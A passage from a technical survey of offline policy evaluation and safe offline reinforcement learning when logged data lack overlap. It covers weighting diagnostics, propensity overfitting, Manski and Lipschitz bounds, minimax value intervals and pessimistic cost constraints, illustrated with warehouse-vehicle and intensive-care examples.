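Mehrabi and Wager also derive weak overlap from two assumptions: the ratio π/β never exceeds e^ζ, and, under either policy, the influence of the starting state shrinks at each step to at most e^(−1/t₀) of its previous size. Weak overlap then holds with δ = 1/(ζ t₀). If π/β is at most 2, δ is 1.44 for t₀ = 1 but only 0.14 for t₀ = 10. Coverage therefore depends less on the length of the run than on how long the effects of past decisions last. In intensive care, for example, too much fluid may damage organs days later.

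The result still requires a known behavior policy and a limit on π/β for every action. It allows for states that are rare in the log but not for actions the drivers never took, such as driving fast in a 2 m aisle. In simulations, the cap greatly reduced errors, but Mehrabi and Wager gave the estimators the exact density ratio, which engineers would have to estimate.

### Why a critic gives an answer without overlap

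Fitted Q evaluation trains a cost critic for one fixed target policy by repeatedly updating the critic on the logged data. The update never divides by β, so an action missing from the log doesn't produce a huge weight or a 0/0. Instead, the critic, usually a neural network, returns an extrapolated value for that action.

Fitted Q evaluation can be very accurate when overlap holds. In the benchmark by Voloshin and colleagues, when data was limited, it was the best of the methods that learn values directly. But they chose policies so that β was positive wherever π was, so the benchmark never tested actions outside β's support.

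Rhee chose fitted Q evaluation for the stroke patients because the effective sample size was too small for trajectory weights, and calls it the "least problematic" option, though it still relies on assumptions. With one definition of reward, it estimated a statistically significant improvement over physicians (p = 0.0002). After Rhee removed the part of the reward that patients' initial condition predicted, the estimated improvement fell by three quarters and was no longer significant. The main fault was in the reward, but the example shows that a small p-value doesn't validate a critic's estimate. The values that the policies' own critics learned in training were even less reliable, at 5 to 131 times the estimates from fitted Q evaluation.

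Agreement between two estimators can also be weak evidence. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose treatments similar to the clinicians' choices and a critic to pick among them. A doubly robust estimate put the policy 0.214 above the clinicians (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), and fitted Q evaluation agreed. But both methods rely on a fitted critic, and a doubly robust estimate can't correct the critic where the log has no matching decisions, so the two methods can make the same mistake. Pei and colleagues note that starting from clinician-like proposals doesn't guarantee that the log covers every selected treatment.

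Engineers therefore need to check coverage separately from the critic. For each logged state, they can count how often drivers or clinicians took the target policy's action in similar states. This would reveal actions they rarely or never took, but not states that only the target policy reaches. To find those states, engineers need density ratios or a simulation, and each depends on further assumptions.

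### How a policy can exploit the weights

*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that withholds treatment from every critical patient. Clinicians rarely do this, so nearly all critical patients have weights close to zero. Most of the deaths then drop out of the estimate, and the policy gets a misleadingly good score.

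Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are moderately ill and have a mortality of 5%. The other 200 are critically ill, and half die with treatment, but all would die without it. Clinicians treat every critical patient, so overall mortality is 14%. The target policy treats the moderately ill as clinicians do but leaves critical patients untreated. Its true mortality is 24%, but the weighted estimate is 5% because only the moderately ill have nonzero weights.

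The effective sample size is 800 out of 1,000, which looks excellent. If clinicians had left two of the 200 critical patients untreated, each of those two would have a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would fall to 48. The diagnostic would look much worse even though the log would contain more information about the dangerous decision. The average weight reveals the gap, since it is 0.8 in the first case and 1 in the second, but dividing by the sum of the weights hides it.

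An optimizer can find such policies without anyone designing them. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, call this propensity overfitting. A policy doesn't affect which patients arrive, so the weights for each kind of patient should average 1. But a policy trained to maximize a weighted estimate can choose unlogged actions for patients whose logged outcomes were bad, which reduces their weights to 0. Estimates of safety costs are especially vulnerable, because removing a costly run always lowers an unnormalized estimate of total cost.

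Liu and colleagues explain why several common precautions don't solve the problem:

- Testing on held-out patients fails because avoiding the same kind of patient improves that estimate too.
- Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy looks best when the estimator divides by the sum of the weights.
- A penalty on variance, or a minimum effective sample size, has little effect if the policy avoids only a few patients with very bad outcomes.
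- A minimum probability under the behavior policy can still allow an action that nobody took in any similar logged state.

Their remedy is to restrict the policy to eligible actions. An action is eligible in state s if the log contains it in some state within distance r of s. They prove that the one-step weights within distance r of any logged state then add up to at least 1 − rL|A|, where |A| is the number of actions and L limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities change between nearby states. With 25 actions, L = 1 and r = 0.02, the sum is at least 0.5, so the weights near a logged state can't all be zero. This guarantee covers only one decision, and the product of the weights over a whole run can still be zero.

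They tested the idea in a simulator of tumor treatment, where they could measure each policy's true value on a scale from 0 for random treatment to 100 for the best known policy. With eligible actions, the true value was 95.9 and the weighted estimate was 1.3 too low. With only a variance penalty, the true value was 77.3 and the estimate was 15.7 too high. On sepsis records, eligible actions gave an effective sample size of 437 out of 2,995 test patients, compared with 289 for the variance penalty alone.

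Eligibility is a weak requirement for safety, because one similar record is enough to make an action eligible, even if the patient in that record was harmed. Eligibility also depends on the measure of distance. If the measure gives little weight to the width of a passage, records of fast driving on the open floor could make fast driving in a narrow aisle eligible.

### Estimated probabilities and misleading averages

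Hospital records don't include β, so it has to be estimated, and small errors compound when the factors for each step are multiplied. If the true probability of each action in a run is 0.50 and the estimate is 0.44, each factor is 14% too large, and the weight of a 20-step run is about 13 times its correct value. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that an average error of 0.06 could change the estimated value by more than 50% in a simple navigation task.

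The errors also tend to be larger for the sickest patients, because there are fewer records of them. Raghu and colleagues measured the distance between estimated and reference action probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. For a neural network, it rose from 0.21 for the least ill sepsis patients to 0.43 for the most ill. Averaging over similar patients gave smaller distances, 0.13 and 0.20. However, the reference probabilities also came from averages over similar patients, which favors this method.

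*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* describes a useful check that compares the mortality predicted for the estimated behavior policy with actual mortality in held-out patients. But overall mortality can match even when the predictions for a small group are wrong, especially if errors in other groups cancel them out.

Effective sample size has the same limitation and is more informative when engineers calculate it separately for each dangerous situation. In the example with 1,000 patients, it is 800 overall, but every critical patient has a weight of zero. The hypotension policies also need to be checked separately for each dangerous situation. In the two regions with the most severe hypotension, two of the three policies recommend no treatment, while clinicians were divided. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have had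 a poor outlook whatever clinicians did, and call for further investigation. They required each region to have at least two treatments with only about ten patients each. Even if none of 11 untreated patients had come to harm, the 95% upper limit on the risk of harm would be 24%.

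## How tightly can cost be bounded where there are no data?

Coverage checks can show that the log contains no fast driving in the aisles, but they cannot determine the safety cost of such driving. Engineers can still bound that cost. A near-miss probability must lie between 0 and 1, and further assumptions can narrow that range. Partial identification means reporting every value consistent with the data and the stated assumptions, instead of picking one.

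### The worst case between known limits

As in the warehouse example, the log determines only the covered part of the target policy's cost per decision. The rest, the uncovered part, comes from decisions outside the log's support. If these make up a share D of the policy's decisions, and every cost lies between l and u, then the uncovered part lies between lD and uD. This is a Manski bound, named after the economist Charles Manski.

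Suppose fast driving on the open floor has an average cost of 0.02. The covered part of the policy's cost is then 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. Fast driving in the aisles makes up 20% of the policy's decisions and has an average cost between 0 and 1, so it adds between 0 and 0.2. The policy's cost is therefore between 0.016 and 0.216, an interval that includes the budget of 0.05. A longer log would make the 0.016 more precise, but the interval would still be 0.2 wide.

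A Manski bound can show whether a policy stays within the safety budget when only a small share of its decisions falls outside the logged data. If driving slowly in the aisles has no safety cost, a policy that drives fast there in at most 3.4% of all its decisions stays within the budget, even if every such decision causes a near miss.

The covered part also relies on an assumption, namely that there are no unmeasured confounders. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) reports that the original bounds, which Manski and the statistician James Robins derived independently, did not require it. Without it, the warehouse interval would be far wider, because drivers went fast in only 30% of their open-floor decisions and the other 70% might have been the dangerous moments. The policy's cost could then be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.765.

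Comparing two policies can be easier than checking one against a budget. Suppose a second policy drives fast in the aisles but slowly on the open floor, where slow driving costs nothing. Its cost is between 0 and 0.2. Both policies do the same thing in the aisles, so the unknown cost there cancels, and the first policy costs exactly 0.016 more than the second. Subtracting the two intervals without using this fact would give a range from 0.184 less to 0.216 more. In *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) use this kind of cancellation to compare a new decision rule with current practice. Their uncertainty comes from unmeasured confounders, and they assume overlap, but the arithmetic is the same. Such a comparison can't show that either policy meets a fixed budget.

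### Limiting how fast the cost can change

The Manski bound allows a near-miss rate of 0.04 in a passage 3 m wide and 1 in a passage 2.99 m wide. Khan and colleagues rule out such jumps by assuming that the expected outcome is Lipschitz, which means that for any two situations x and x′,

| c(x) − c(x′) | ≤ L × dist(x, x′).

Here c(x) is the expected cost of fast driving in situation x, dist is a chosen measure of distance, and L is the steepest slope allowed. The condition applies to the expected cost, not to single outcomes, because the same passage may have a near miss one day and none the next.

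To find the highest cost that fits this assumption, Khan and colleagues set up a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Give each recorded situation xᵢ an unknown cost tᵢ. For an upper limit on cost, the program is to

maximize (1/n) Σ π(fast | xᵢ) tᵢ over the uncovered situations,

subject to | tᵢ − tⱼ | ≤ L × dist(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair, tᵢ = ĉ(xᵢ) in every covered situation, and 0 ≤ tᵢ ≤ 1.

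The estimates ĉ come from a model fitted to the covered records. Minimizing the same sum gives the lower limit. With n records there are about n² constraints, and the worst-case running time of a general solver grows in proportion to n⁵. But this program has a simple solution, which takes only about n² operations:

tᵢ = the smaller of 1 and the lowest value of ĉ(xⱼ) + L × dist(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all covered situations xⱼ.

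The formula works because uncovered situations never tighten each other's limits. Suppose the cost at 3 m is 0.04, L is 0.1 per meter, and the log covers neither 2.5 m nor 2 m. The limit at 2 m, calculated directly from 3 m, is 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14. Going through 2.5 m gives the same limit, 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.14. With more than one covariate, the detour is usually longer than the direct route and gives a looser limit, and by the triangle inequality it can never be shorter. Khan and colleagues call this the no-interaction property. This property can fail under other assumptions, and solving the program then requires a general solver.

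Khan and colleagues prove that the calculated limits converge to the tightest ones that the Lipschitz assumption allows, provided that ĉ becomes accurate everywhere in the covered region and the records eventually fill it. Convergence can be slow because the limits depend on the cost at particular points, often at the edge of the covered region, and the cost at a point is harder to estimate than an average. Apart from a logarithmic factor, halving the typical error takes 8 times as many records with one covariate and 128 times as many with five. For the Manski limits, it takes only 4 times as many, however many covariates there are. Khan and colleagues also prove that no other method can do substantially better under the Lipschitz assumption.

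### How wide the intervals are in practice

Khan and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets that they turned into decision problems with known answers. In the first, the action is to guess which of four classes a yeast record belongs to, and the outcome is 1 if the guess is right. The target policy draws its guesses from a fitted model's probabilities. The behavior policy does the same but never makes a guess whose probability is below 5%. All eight covariates lie between 0 and 1.

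The linear program has no solution if ĉ itself changes faster than L allows, so the data can rule out small values of L. With samples of 10,000 records, this happened every time for L = 1 and 89% of the time for L = 2. With L = 3, the program always had a solution, and the interval came within 0.01 of containing the true value in 65% of samples of 1,000 records and 97% of samples of 10,000. The Manski interval did so in 75% and 99%. Its assumption holds by construction here, so its misses come from sampling error, which neither interval accounts for. A safety check would need an extra margin for this error. Khan and colleagues leave confidence intervals for the Lipschitz limits to future work.

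Khan and colleagues also compared the width of their intervals with those from an earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, after reducing each covariate to whether it was below 0.5. With L = 1, their intervals averaged 0.0031 wide for 1,000 records and 0.0017 for 3,000. The earlier method's intervals were 43% to 58% wider because it replaces ĉ with a confidence limit that holds for all situations at once. Khan and colleagues consider this needlessly loose for evaluating a policy, but for a safety budget, some of the extra width helps protect against sampling error.

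The second dataset contains visits to Yahoo's front page, where the featured article was chosen at random. Khan and colleagues simulated a cautious behavior policy by discarding records so that users with a score of 0.5 or less on one covariate saw only articles from a favored half. The target policies lowered this cutoff, so some of these users could also see the other articles. The outcome was whether the user clicked.

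| Cutoff of the target policy | Visits without overlap | Lipschitz interval (L = 1) narrower than Manski by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

The smoothness assumption helps most when the target policy stays close to the old one, because each uncovered visit then has a similar covered visit. A model fitted to the covered visits and used without bounds overestimated the click rate. The intervals widened as this error grew, and for larger values of L they consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the original random data.

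### The break-even slope

In the warehouse, the covered situation nearest to a 2 m aisle is open floor 3 m wide. If fast driving there has a near-miss rate of 0.04, and the rate changes by at most 0.1 per meter, the rate in the aisles is at most 0.14. The lower limit is 0 because 0.04 − 0.1 is negative. The policy's cost is therefore between 0.016 and 0.016 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.044, and even the upper limit is within the budget.

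This verdict depends on the slope:

| Steepest slope allowed, per meter | Highest near-miss rate in the aisles | Interval for the policy's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.022 to 0.026 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.016 to 0.034 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.016 to 0.044 |
| 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.016 to 0.050 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.016 to 0.064 |
| 0.96 or more | 1 | 0.016 to 0.216 |

Khan and colleagues suggest starting from what the policy has to achieve, rather than committing to one value of L in advance. The next steps are to find the smoothness needed to guarantee that result and ask whether that much smoothness is plausible. In the Yahoo data, for example, the policy with a cutoff of 0.3 is certain to reach a click rate of 4.5% if L is at most 0.5.

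For a cost budget b, the break-even slope is

L* = [ (b − C₁) / D − c₀ ] / distance,

where C₁ is the covered part of the cost, D is the uncovered share of decisions, and c₀ is the cost at the nearest covered point. The formula applies when all the uncovered decisions are equally far from that point. In the warehouse, L* = (0.034 / 0.2 − 0.04) / 1 = 0.13 per meter.

An engineer could report, "The policy meets its budget if the near-miss rate of fast driving rises by no more than 0.13 per meter as passages narrow from 3 m to 2 m. On the logged open floor, the steepest rise was 0.01 per meter." A safety officer who knows the aisles can dispute that statement, whereas a point estimate of 0.026 would not show the assumption behind it.

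The break-even slope should also allow for sampling error at the edge of the covered region. If the rate of 0.04 at 3 m comes from only 200 fast decisions, its one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.06, and the break-even slope falls to about 0.11.

### Is a smooth cost believable?

The log can show that a proposed limit on the slope is too low, as in the yeast data, but it can't show that the limit is high enough. Khan and colleagues warn that the true outcome may be much less smooth where there are no records. A slope of 0.01 on the open floor is therefore weak evidence that the slope stays below 0.13 in narrower passages.

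Smoothness assumptions suit safety costs poorly, because harm often begins at a threshold such as contact. Suppose a vehicle can pass a pedestrian safely only in passages wider than 2.2 m. Small variations in steering would blur the threshold, so the expected cost might rise from 0.05 to 0.5 as the passage narrows by 20 cm, instead of jumping. That is still a slope of 2.25 per meter, 17 times the break-even value. The policy's cost would be 0.116, more than twice its budget, and the open-floor records would be the same.

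The choice of distance measure can by itself change whether the policy is shown to be within its budget. Suppose the near-miss rate falls in a straight line from 0.04 at 3 m to 0.01 at 6 m, and stays at 0.01 on wider floor. Measured in meters, the smallest slope that fits the log is 0.01, which limits the rate at 2 m to 0.05. But an engineer might think the measure should reflect how precisely the vehicle has to steer. For a vehicle 1.2 m wide, one such measure is 1 / (width − 1.2). On this scale, the same rates change fastest just below 6 m, so the smallest slope that fits the log is 0.23, and the 2 m aisles are 0.69 units from the 3 m floor. The limit at 2 m becomes 0.04 + 0.23 × 0.69 = 0.20, and the policy's cost could be as high as 0.056, which is over budget, whereas the limit calculated in meters keeps it within budget.

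With many covariates, most situations are far apart on any such scale, so the bounds become loose. Categorical covariates cause a different problem, since the cost may change completely from one category to the next.

With a break-even slope, people can at least use other knowledge to address these doubts. For example, they may know the direction of an effect. Khan and colleagues show that their approach also works if the outcome is monotone, meaning that it never falls as some risk factor rises. If narrower passages are never safer, the near-miss rate in the aisles is at least 0.04, and the policy's cost is at least 0.024. This raises the lower limit but doesn't help to show that the policy is safe. For an upper limit, the log must contain a situation at least as dangerous as the uncovered one. For example, if drivers had gone fast in 2 m aisles with heavy loads and had a near-miss rate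 of 0.1, and lighter loads are never more dangerous, then the rate with light loads would be at most 0.1.

Physical knowledge or a small supervised trial can help more. Tests with dummies at 2.5 m would leave a gap of only half a meter, and if they gave a rate of 0.06, the break-even slope would rise to 0.22 per meter. They could also reveal a threshold between 2.5 m and 3 m, but not the one at 2.2 m.

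Some methods return to a single estimate by making a different assumption. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) uses the situation at an earlier time. Suppose vehicles leave a junction for either the open floor or an aisle. Drivers who had just passed the junction sometimes went fast, so the log has overlap at the junction but none in the aisles. The estimate is unbiased if, for vehicles from the same junction, the cost model's error for fast driving is the same in an aisle as on the open floor. A model that underestimates the danger only in aisles breaks this condition, and the log has no records of fast driving in aisles to reveal this.

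### Accepting a small permanent gap

Bounds are also useful when an action is possible but so rare that one heavily weighted record can raise the cost estimate by 0.1. If such records come only from a few very narrow aisles that make up 1% of decisions, treating these aisles as uncovered adds at most 0.01 to the upper limit, regardless of what the records contain.

Susmann and colleagues develop this idea for the average effect of a treatment, which is the difference between the average outcome if everyone received the treatment and the average if nobody did. Let e(x) be the probability that a person with covariates x receives it, and let outcomes lie between 0 and 1. For people with e(x) ≤ k, where k is a small threshold, the method replaces the average outcome with treatment by its limits of 0 and 1. For people with e(x) ≥ 1 − k, it does the same for the outcome without treatment. The resulting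 interval has a width of

P( e(x) ≤ k ) + P( e(x) ≥ 1 − k ).

Trimming would drop these people, so the result would apply only to the rest, whereas the interval still applies to the whole population. However, this gap never closes for a fixed k, even with unlimited data.

In return, the limits are much easier to estimate. Susmann and colleagues use a gradual threshold, because with a sharp one a tiny error in e(x) could move a person from one group to the other. They designed the gradual threshold so that it can only widen the interval. The sampling error of the limits then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even when probabilities near 0 or 1 are so common that no standard estimator of the effect itself can achieve that rate. Analysts can also try many thresholds and keep the narrowest interval, provided they apply a correction, which in the researchers' experience widened the margins for sampling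 error by roughly 10%.

They applied the method to 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom received a heart catheter within 24 hours, to estimate the catheter's effect on 30-day survival. Some of the weights were so large that the usual 95% confidence interval covered every possible effect, from −1 to 1. The new interval was −0.10 to −0.03, which means that survival was 3 to 10 percentage points lower with the catheter, if the 72 recorded covariates capture all the confounding. The method worked well here because only a very small group had extreme probabilities of receiving the catheter.

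The advantage shrinks or disappears when there are no extreme weights. In simulated samples of 1,000 with at least one weight above 100, the interval's average width was 0.17, compared with 1.35 for the usual method. In ordinary samples of 100, the usual method's interval was typically narrower, with a median width of 0.41 compared with 0.51. For the original warehouse, where 20% of the target policy's decisions have no overlap, the gap would be 0.2, the same as the Manski bound.

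### When the next states are also unknown

All the calculations so far assume we know how often the policy will be in each situation. But over many steps, an uncovered action may lead to states that the policy would otherwise never reach. *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization* (Jiang and Huang, 2020) considers a simple case in which the log covers some states completely and others not at all. In this case, the cautious version of its method assumes that the policy never leaves an uncovered state and always earns the lowest possible reward there. For a safety cost, this means assuming the highest possible cost at every later step.

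Such a bound can be very wide. Suppose that driving fast in an aisle could lead to anything, that each decision has a 20% chance of being in an aisle until one is, and that γ = 0.9. In the worst case, every decision from the first aisle onward causes a near miss. The interval for the average cost per decision then widens from [0.016, 0.216] to [0.006, 0.72].

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration*, narrow the range by assuming that the critic is smooth. For costs, their upper limit comes from repeating two steps:

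Q̄(x) = the lowest value of qⱼ + η × dist(x, xⱼ) over all logged pairs xⱼ,

qᵢ ← cᵢ + γ E[ Q̄(s′ᵢ, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π.

Here x is a state-action pair, η is the steepest slope allowed for the critic, and qᵢ is the current upper limit for logged pair i. This resembles the ordinary critic update, except that an unlogged action gets an upper limit instead of an estimate. With a suitable starting point, each repetition lowers the limit and keeps it valid, so the calculation can stop at any time. The method assumes that costs and next states are deterministic.

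Tang and colleagues prove that the gap between the upper and lower limits is at most 2ηε / (1 − γ), where ε is the greatest distance from any pair to the nearest logged one. But η is hard to justify, because the critic's slope depends on how the world responds as well as on the immediate cost. For a policy that always takes the same action, such as driving fast, they show that

η ≤ (slope of the immediate cost) / (1 − γK), if γK < 1.

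K is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. Suppose the immediate cost has a slope of 0.1 per meter, γ is 0.9 and ε is 1 m. If each step preserves distances, so that K = 1, then η is at most 1 and the guaranteed gap is 20, although the total cost can never exceed 10. If each step halves distances, the guaranteed gap is 3.6. If small differences grow by 20% per step, γK is 1.08 and the formula gives no limit. The actual intervals may be narrower than these guarantees. Still, Tang and colleagues used a γ of only 0.75 in their experiment with a simulator of HIV treatment to keep η reasonable.

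As with a single decision, η is too small if the upper limit falls below the lower one anywhere. Passing this check doesn't prove that η is large enough, because adding a small, steep bump between the logged records gives another critic that fits them equally well.

Jiang and Huang replace the smoothness assumption with a choice of models. Their minimax value interval uses a set of candidate critics q and a set of candidate weights w. Rescaled to an average cost per decision, it is based on the expression

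F(w, q) = (1 − γ) E[ q(s₀, a₀) ] + E_μ[ w(s, a) ( c + γ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ) ].

Like the doubly robust estimator, F equals the policy's true cost if either q is the true critic or w is the true density ratio. For any w, the lowest and highest values of F over all candidate critics therefore enclose the true cost if the true critic is among the candidates. The method searches for the weights that make this interval as narrow as possible. Because the true density ratio also makes F correct, the interval is valid if either the candidate critics include the true critic or the candidate weights include the true density ratio.

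Outside the support, only one of these two safeguards remains. The true density ratio doesn't exist there, so no set of weights can contain it, and the bound depends entirely on the candidate critics. In the warehouse example, suppose γ = 0, so that only the immediate cost counts. If the candidates include every function between 0 and 1, the interval is the Manski interval, 0.016 to 0.216. If they include only functions with a slope of at most 0.1 per meter, it is 0.016 to 0.044. But if no candidate depends on the width of the passage, a weight of 4.2 on the fast open-floor records makes F equal to 0.02 for all of them. The interval then shrinks to that single point, well under the budget, even if fast driving in the aisles has a near-miss rate of 0.5 and the policy's true cost is 0.116.

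Jiang and Huang warn that users can't verify the assumption that one of the sets contains the truth, and that the intervals need careful interpretation. Their basic theory also leaves out sampling error. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the interval often missed the true value when there were few records. Repeating the calculation on resampled data widened the interval moderately, so that it contained the true value every time. Resampling would not help with candidate critics that ignore width, because each new sample would contain only the same kinds of driving as the log.

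## What does pessimism guarantee when the cost is a constraint?

The bounds so far apply to a policy that engineers have already chosen. An optimizer compares many policies and picks one based on their estimated rewards and costs, which favors policies whose costs are underestimated. Pessimism replaces each reward estimate with its lower confidence limit and each cost estimate with its upper confidence limit before the optimizer chooses. Most of the theory concerns rewards, and the guarantee changes for a cost that must stay within a budget.

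### Pessimism about rewards

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It needs an uncertainty term Γ(s, a) that bounds the estimation error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated update must be within Γ(s, a) of the exact one for every state and action at once. For a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm starts at the last step and works backward:

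1. Estimate the value of each action as its reward plus the value already calculated for the next state.
2. Subtract Γ(s, a).
3. Raise negative results to 0, and lower any result that exceeds the number of remaining steps to that number.
4. Choose the action with the highest result, which becomes the value of the state.

For a single decision, the proof takes one line. Let R(a) be the true reward of action a, and let L(a) be its estimated reward minus Γ(a). The algorithm picks the action â with the highest L. For any other action a*,

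R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(a*) ≤ 2Γ(a*).

The first step holds because L(â) is a valid lower limit, and the second because no action has a higher one. The bound doesn't depend on the uncertainty of the chosen action. If a* is a good action with many records, the algorithm loses little compared with a*, however poorly the log covers the other actions.

Over H steps, the loss compared with the best policy is at most 2 Σ E[ Γ(sₕ, aₕ) ], averaged over the paths the best policy takes. Without the penalty, the bound would need a second term for errors along the chosen policy's own path. Jin and colleagues call this term "spurious correlation" because the same log determines both the errors and the choice of policy. The same selection effect makes the lowest of ten cost estimates too low.

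In a task with a small table of states, Γ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of records of the state-action pair. The learned policy can therefore do better than the drivers who produced the log, if they sometimes took the best actions and often took worse ones. Jin and colleagues also prove that, when rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on pessimism in the worst case by more than a factor that grows with the number of features and steps.

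### An upper limit on cost

For a cost, the algorithm adds Γ instead of subtracting it. Suppose the resulting critic Q̄ satisfies

Q̄(s, a) ≥ c(s, a) + γ E[ Q̄(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π,

for every pair that policy π visits. Applying the inequality to Q̄(s′, a′), and then again to the pair after that, gives

Q̄(s, a) ≥ E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] = Q(s, a),

because the leftover term γᵗ Q̄ shrinks to zero. Averaging over starting states gives an upper limit C̄(π) that is at least the true cost C(π). If C̄(π) ≤ b, then C(π) ≤ C̄(π) ≤ b, so the policy is within its budget. The argument fails only if the uncertainty term itself fails, which has probability at most δ. It holds even though the optimizer chose π by looking at the limits, provided they are valid for all the policies it could have chosen.

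Hoeffding's inequality gives such a limit for a single decision. For n independent costs between 0 and 1, the one-sided 95% limit is the average plus √(ln 20 / 2n). The added term is 0.87 for two records, so two fast aisle decisions without a near miss give an upper limit of 0.87. (The exact limit was 0.78, but Hoeffding's inequality also covers costs other than 0 and 1.) For 2,000 records the added term is only 0.027, so an action with an average cost of 0.02 has a limit of 0.047. An optimizer that minimizes cost would therefore switch from the first action to the second if it compared upper limits instead of averages.

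The limits for several actions must all hold at once, so engineers can divide the 5% risk of error among them. A width of 0.03 takes about 1,700 records for one action, about 2,900 per action for ten actions, and about 9,300 per action for a million. The number of records needed per action therefore grows slowly as actions are added, but each action must have its own records.

Suppose a log of 10,000 decisions in the warehouse shows an average cost of 0.02 for fast driving on the open floor and no near misses at low speed. If we divide the 5% among the three kinds of logged decision and assign fast driving in the aisles the highest possible cost, 1, we get the following limits. The estimates in the middle column assume that the aisles are like the open floor.

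| Policy | Estimated cost | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 0.022 |
| Fast on the open floor, slow in the aisles | 0.016 | 0.046 |
| Always fast | 0.020 | 0.239 |

All three estimates are within the budget of 0.05, but only the first two policies also have limits within it. A pessimistic optimizer would choose the second policy, which moves more goods than the first.

Poor coverage has a different effect on a constraint than on a reward. For a reward, more uncertainty gradually lowers the guaranteed performance. A constraint either admits a policy or rejects it, and a safe policy is certain to pass only if

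C(π) + 2 Σ d(s, a) Γ(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ b.

The guarantee is relative only to policies that pass this test, and some safe policies don't pass. If a single logged action has a true cost of 0.02, about 1,700 records are usually enough to bring the upper limit on its cost down to around 0.05. If its true cost is 0.045, that takes about 60,000 records.

### Coverage of one policy or of all

The concentrability of a policy π, written m(π), is the largest density ratio over all pairs. All-policy concentrability is the largest m(π) among the policies under consideration. In the warehouse, m is 1.4 for always driving slowly, 3.3 for driving fast only on the open floor, and infinite for always driving fast, so all-policy concentrability is infinite. It would be 1,000 if the log contained two fast aisle decisions in 10,000.

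Jiang and Xie compare the bounds on an algorithm's loss with and without pessimism. If the algorithm optimizes plain estimates, the bound is proportional to √(max m(π) / n), where the maximum is over all policies and n is the number of records. With pessimism, the bound is proportional to √(m(π*) / n), where π* is any policy we want to compete with. If max m(π) is 1,000 and m(π*) is 3.3, optimizing plain estimates takes about 300 times as many records to guarantee the same accuracy.

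Covering every policy can be impractical even if engineers design the log themselves. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two actions and 20 decisions, there are about a million paths, so all-policy concentrability is at least a million for any log. Covering one good path is much easier, but the log then gives no accurate cost for the others. A valid upper limit on cost keeps the optimizer away from those other paths but doesn't show whether they are dangerous.

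Calculating m(π) requires knowing how the world responds, so engineers usually can't base the penalty on it. Jiang and Xie describe an alternative that keeps every candidate critic that fits the log about as well as sampling error allows, then evaluates each policy with the least favorable one. For a cost, that is the critic with the highest estimate. With high probability, this estimate is a valid upper bound on the policy's cost if each policy's true critic is among the candidates.

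### When coverage and a correct critic are not enough

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that learning can be inefficient even when the log covers every policy and the candidate critics include the right one. Their example has two actions and two candidate critics, one of which is exactly right for every policy, and all-policy concentrability is at most 16. Yet any algorithm needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

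The example has a single decision that matters. Action 1 has a known value. Action 2 leads to a random "planted" state, and from there either to X, which has value at every later step, or to Y, which has none. The log also contains "unplanted" states that no policy can reach, which lead to Z or Y. Nothing in the records marks which states are planted, and there are two possible worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
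|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of intermediate records that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of intermediate records that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The last two rows are the same in both worlds, so an algorithm can't distinguish the worlds from these overall frequencies. It has to find the same intermediate state in several records, which is rare when there are far more states than records. Foster and colleagues call the cause of this difficulty over-coverage, since the records of unreachable states hide the records that matter.

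The example uses rewards, but if X is a state where harm occurs at every step, action 2 has twice the cost in World 2 as in World 1. A budget halfway between the two costs would allow action 2 only in World 1. A pessimistic learner would assume the higher cost and reject action 2, and rejecting it is safe in both worlds. The lower bound therefore doesn't undermine the safety argument, but it means the learner may have to reject a good policy until the log is very large.

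The difficulty remains when real policies generate the records. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of records needed is still at least polynomial in the number of states, or else exponential in either the concentrability or the length of the task.

Stronger assumptions avoid the problem. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, collects results on which combinations are enough, mainly for critics that are linear in known features:

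| Assumption about the critics | Policies the log covers | Form of the log | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy's true critic is a candidate | All | Any | No |
| Every policy's true critic is a candidate | All | Complete runs | Yes |
| Bellman completeness | All | Any | Yes |
| Rewards and transitions linear in the features | One | Complete runs | Yes |
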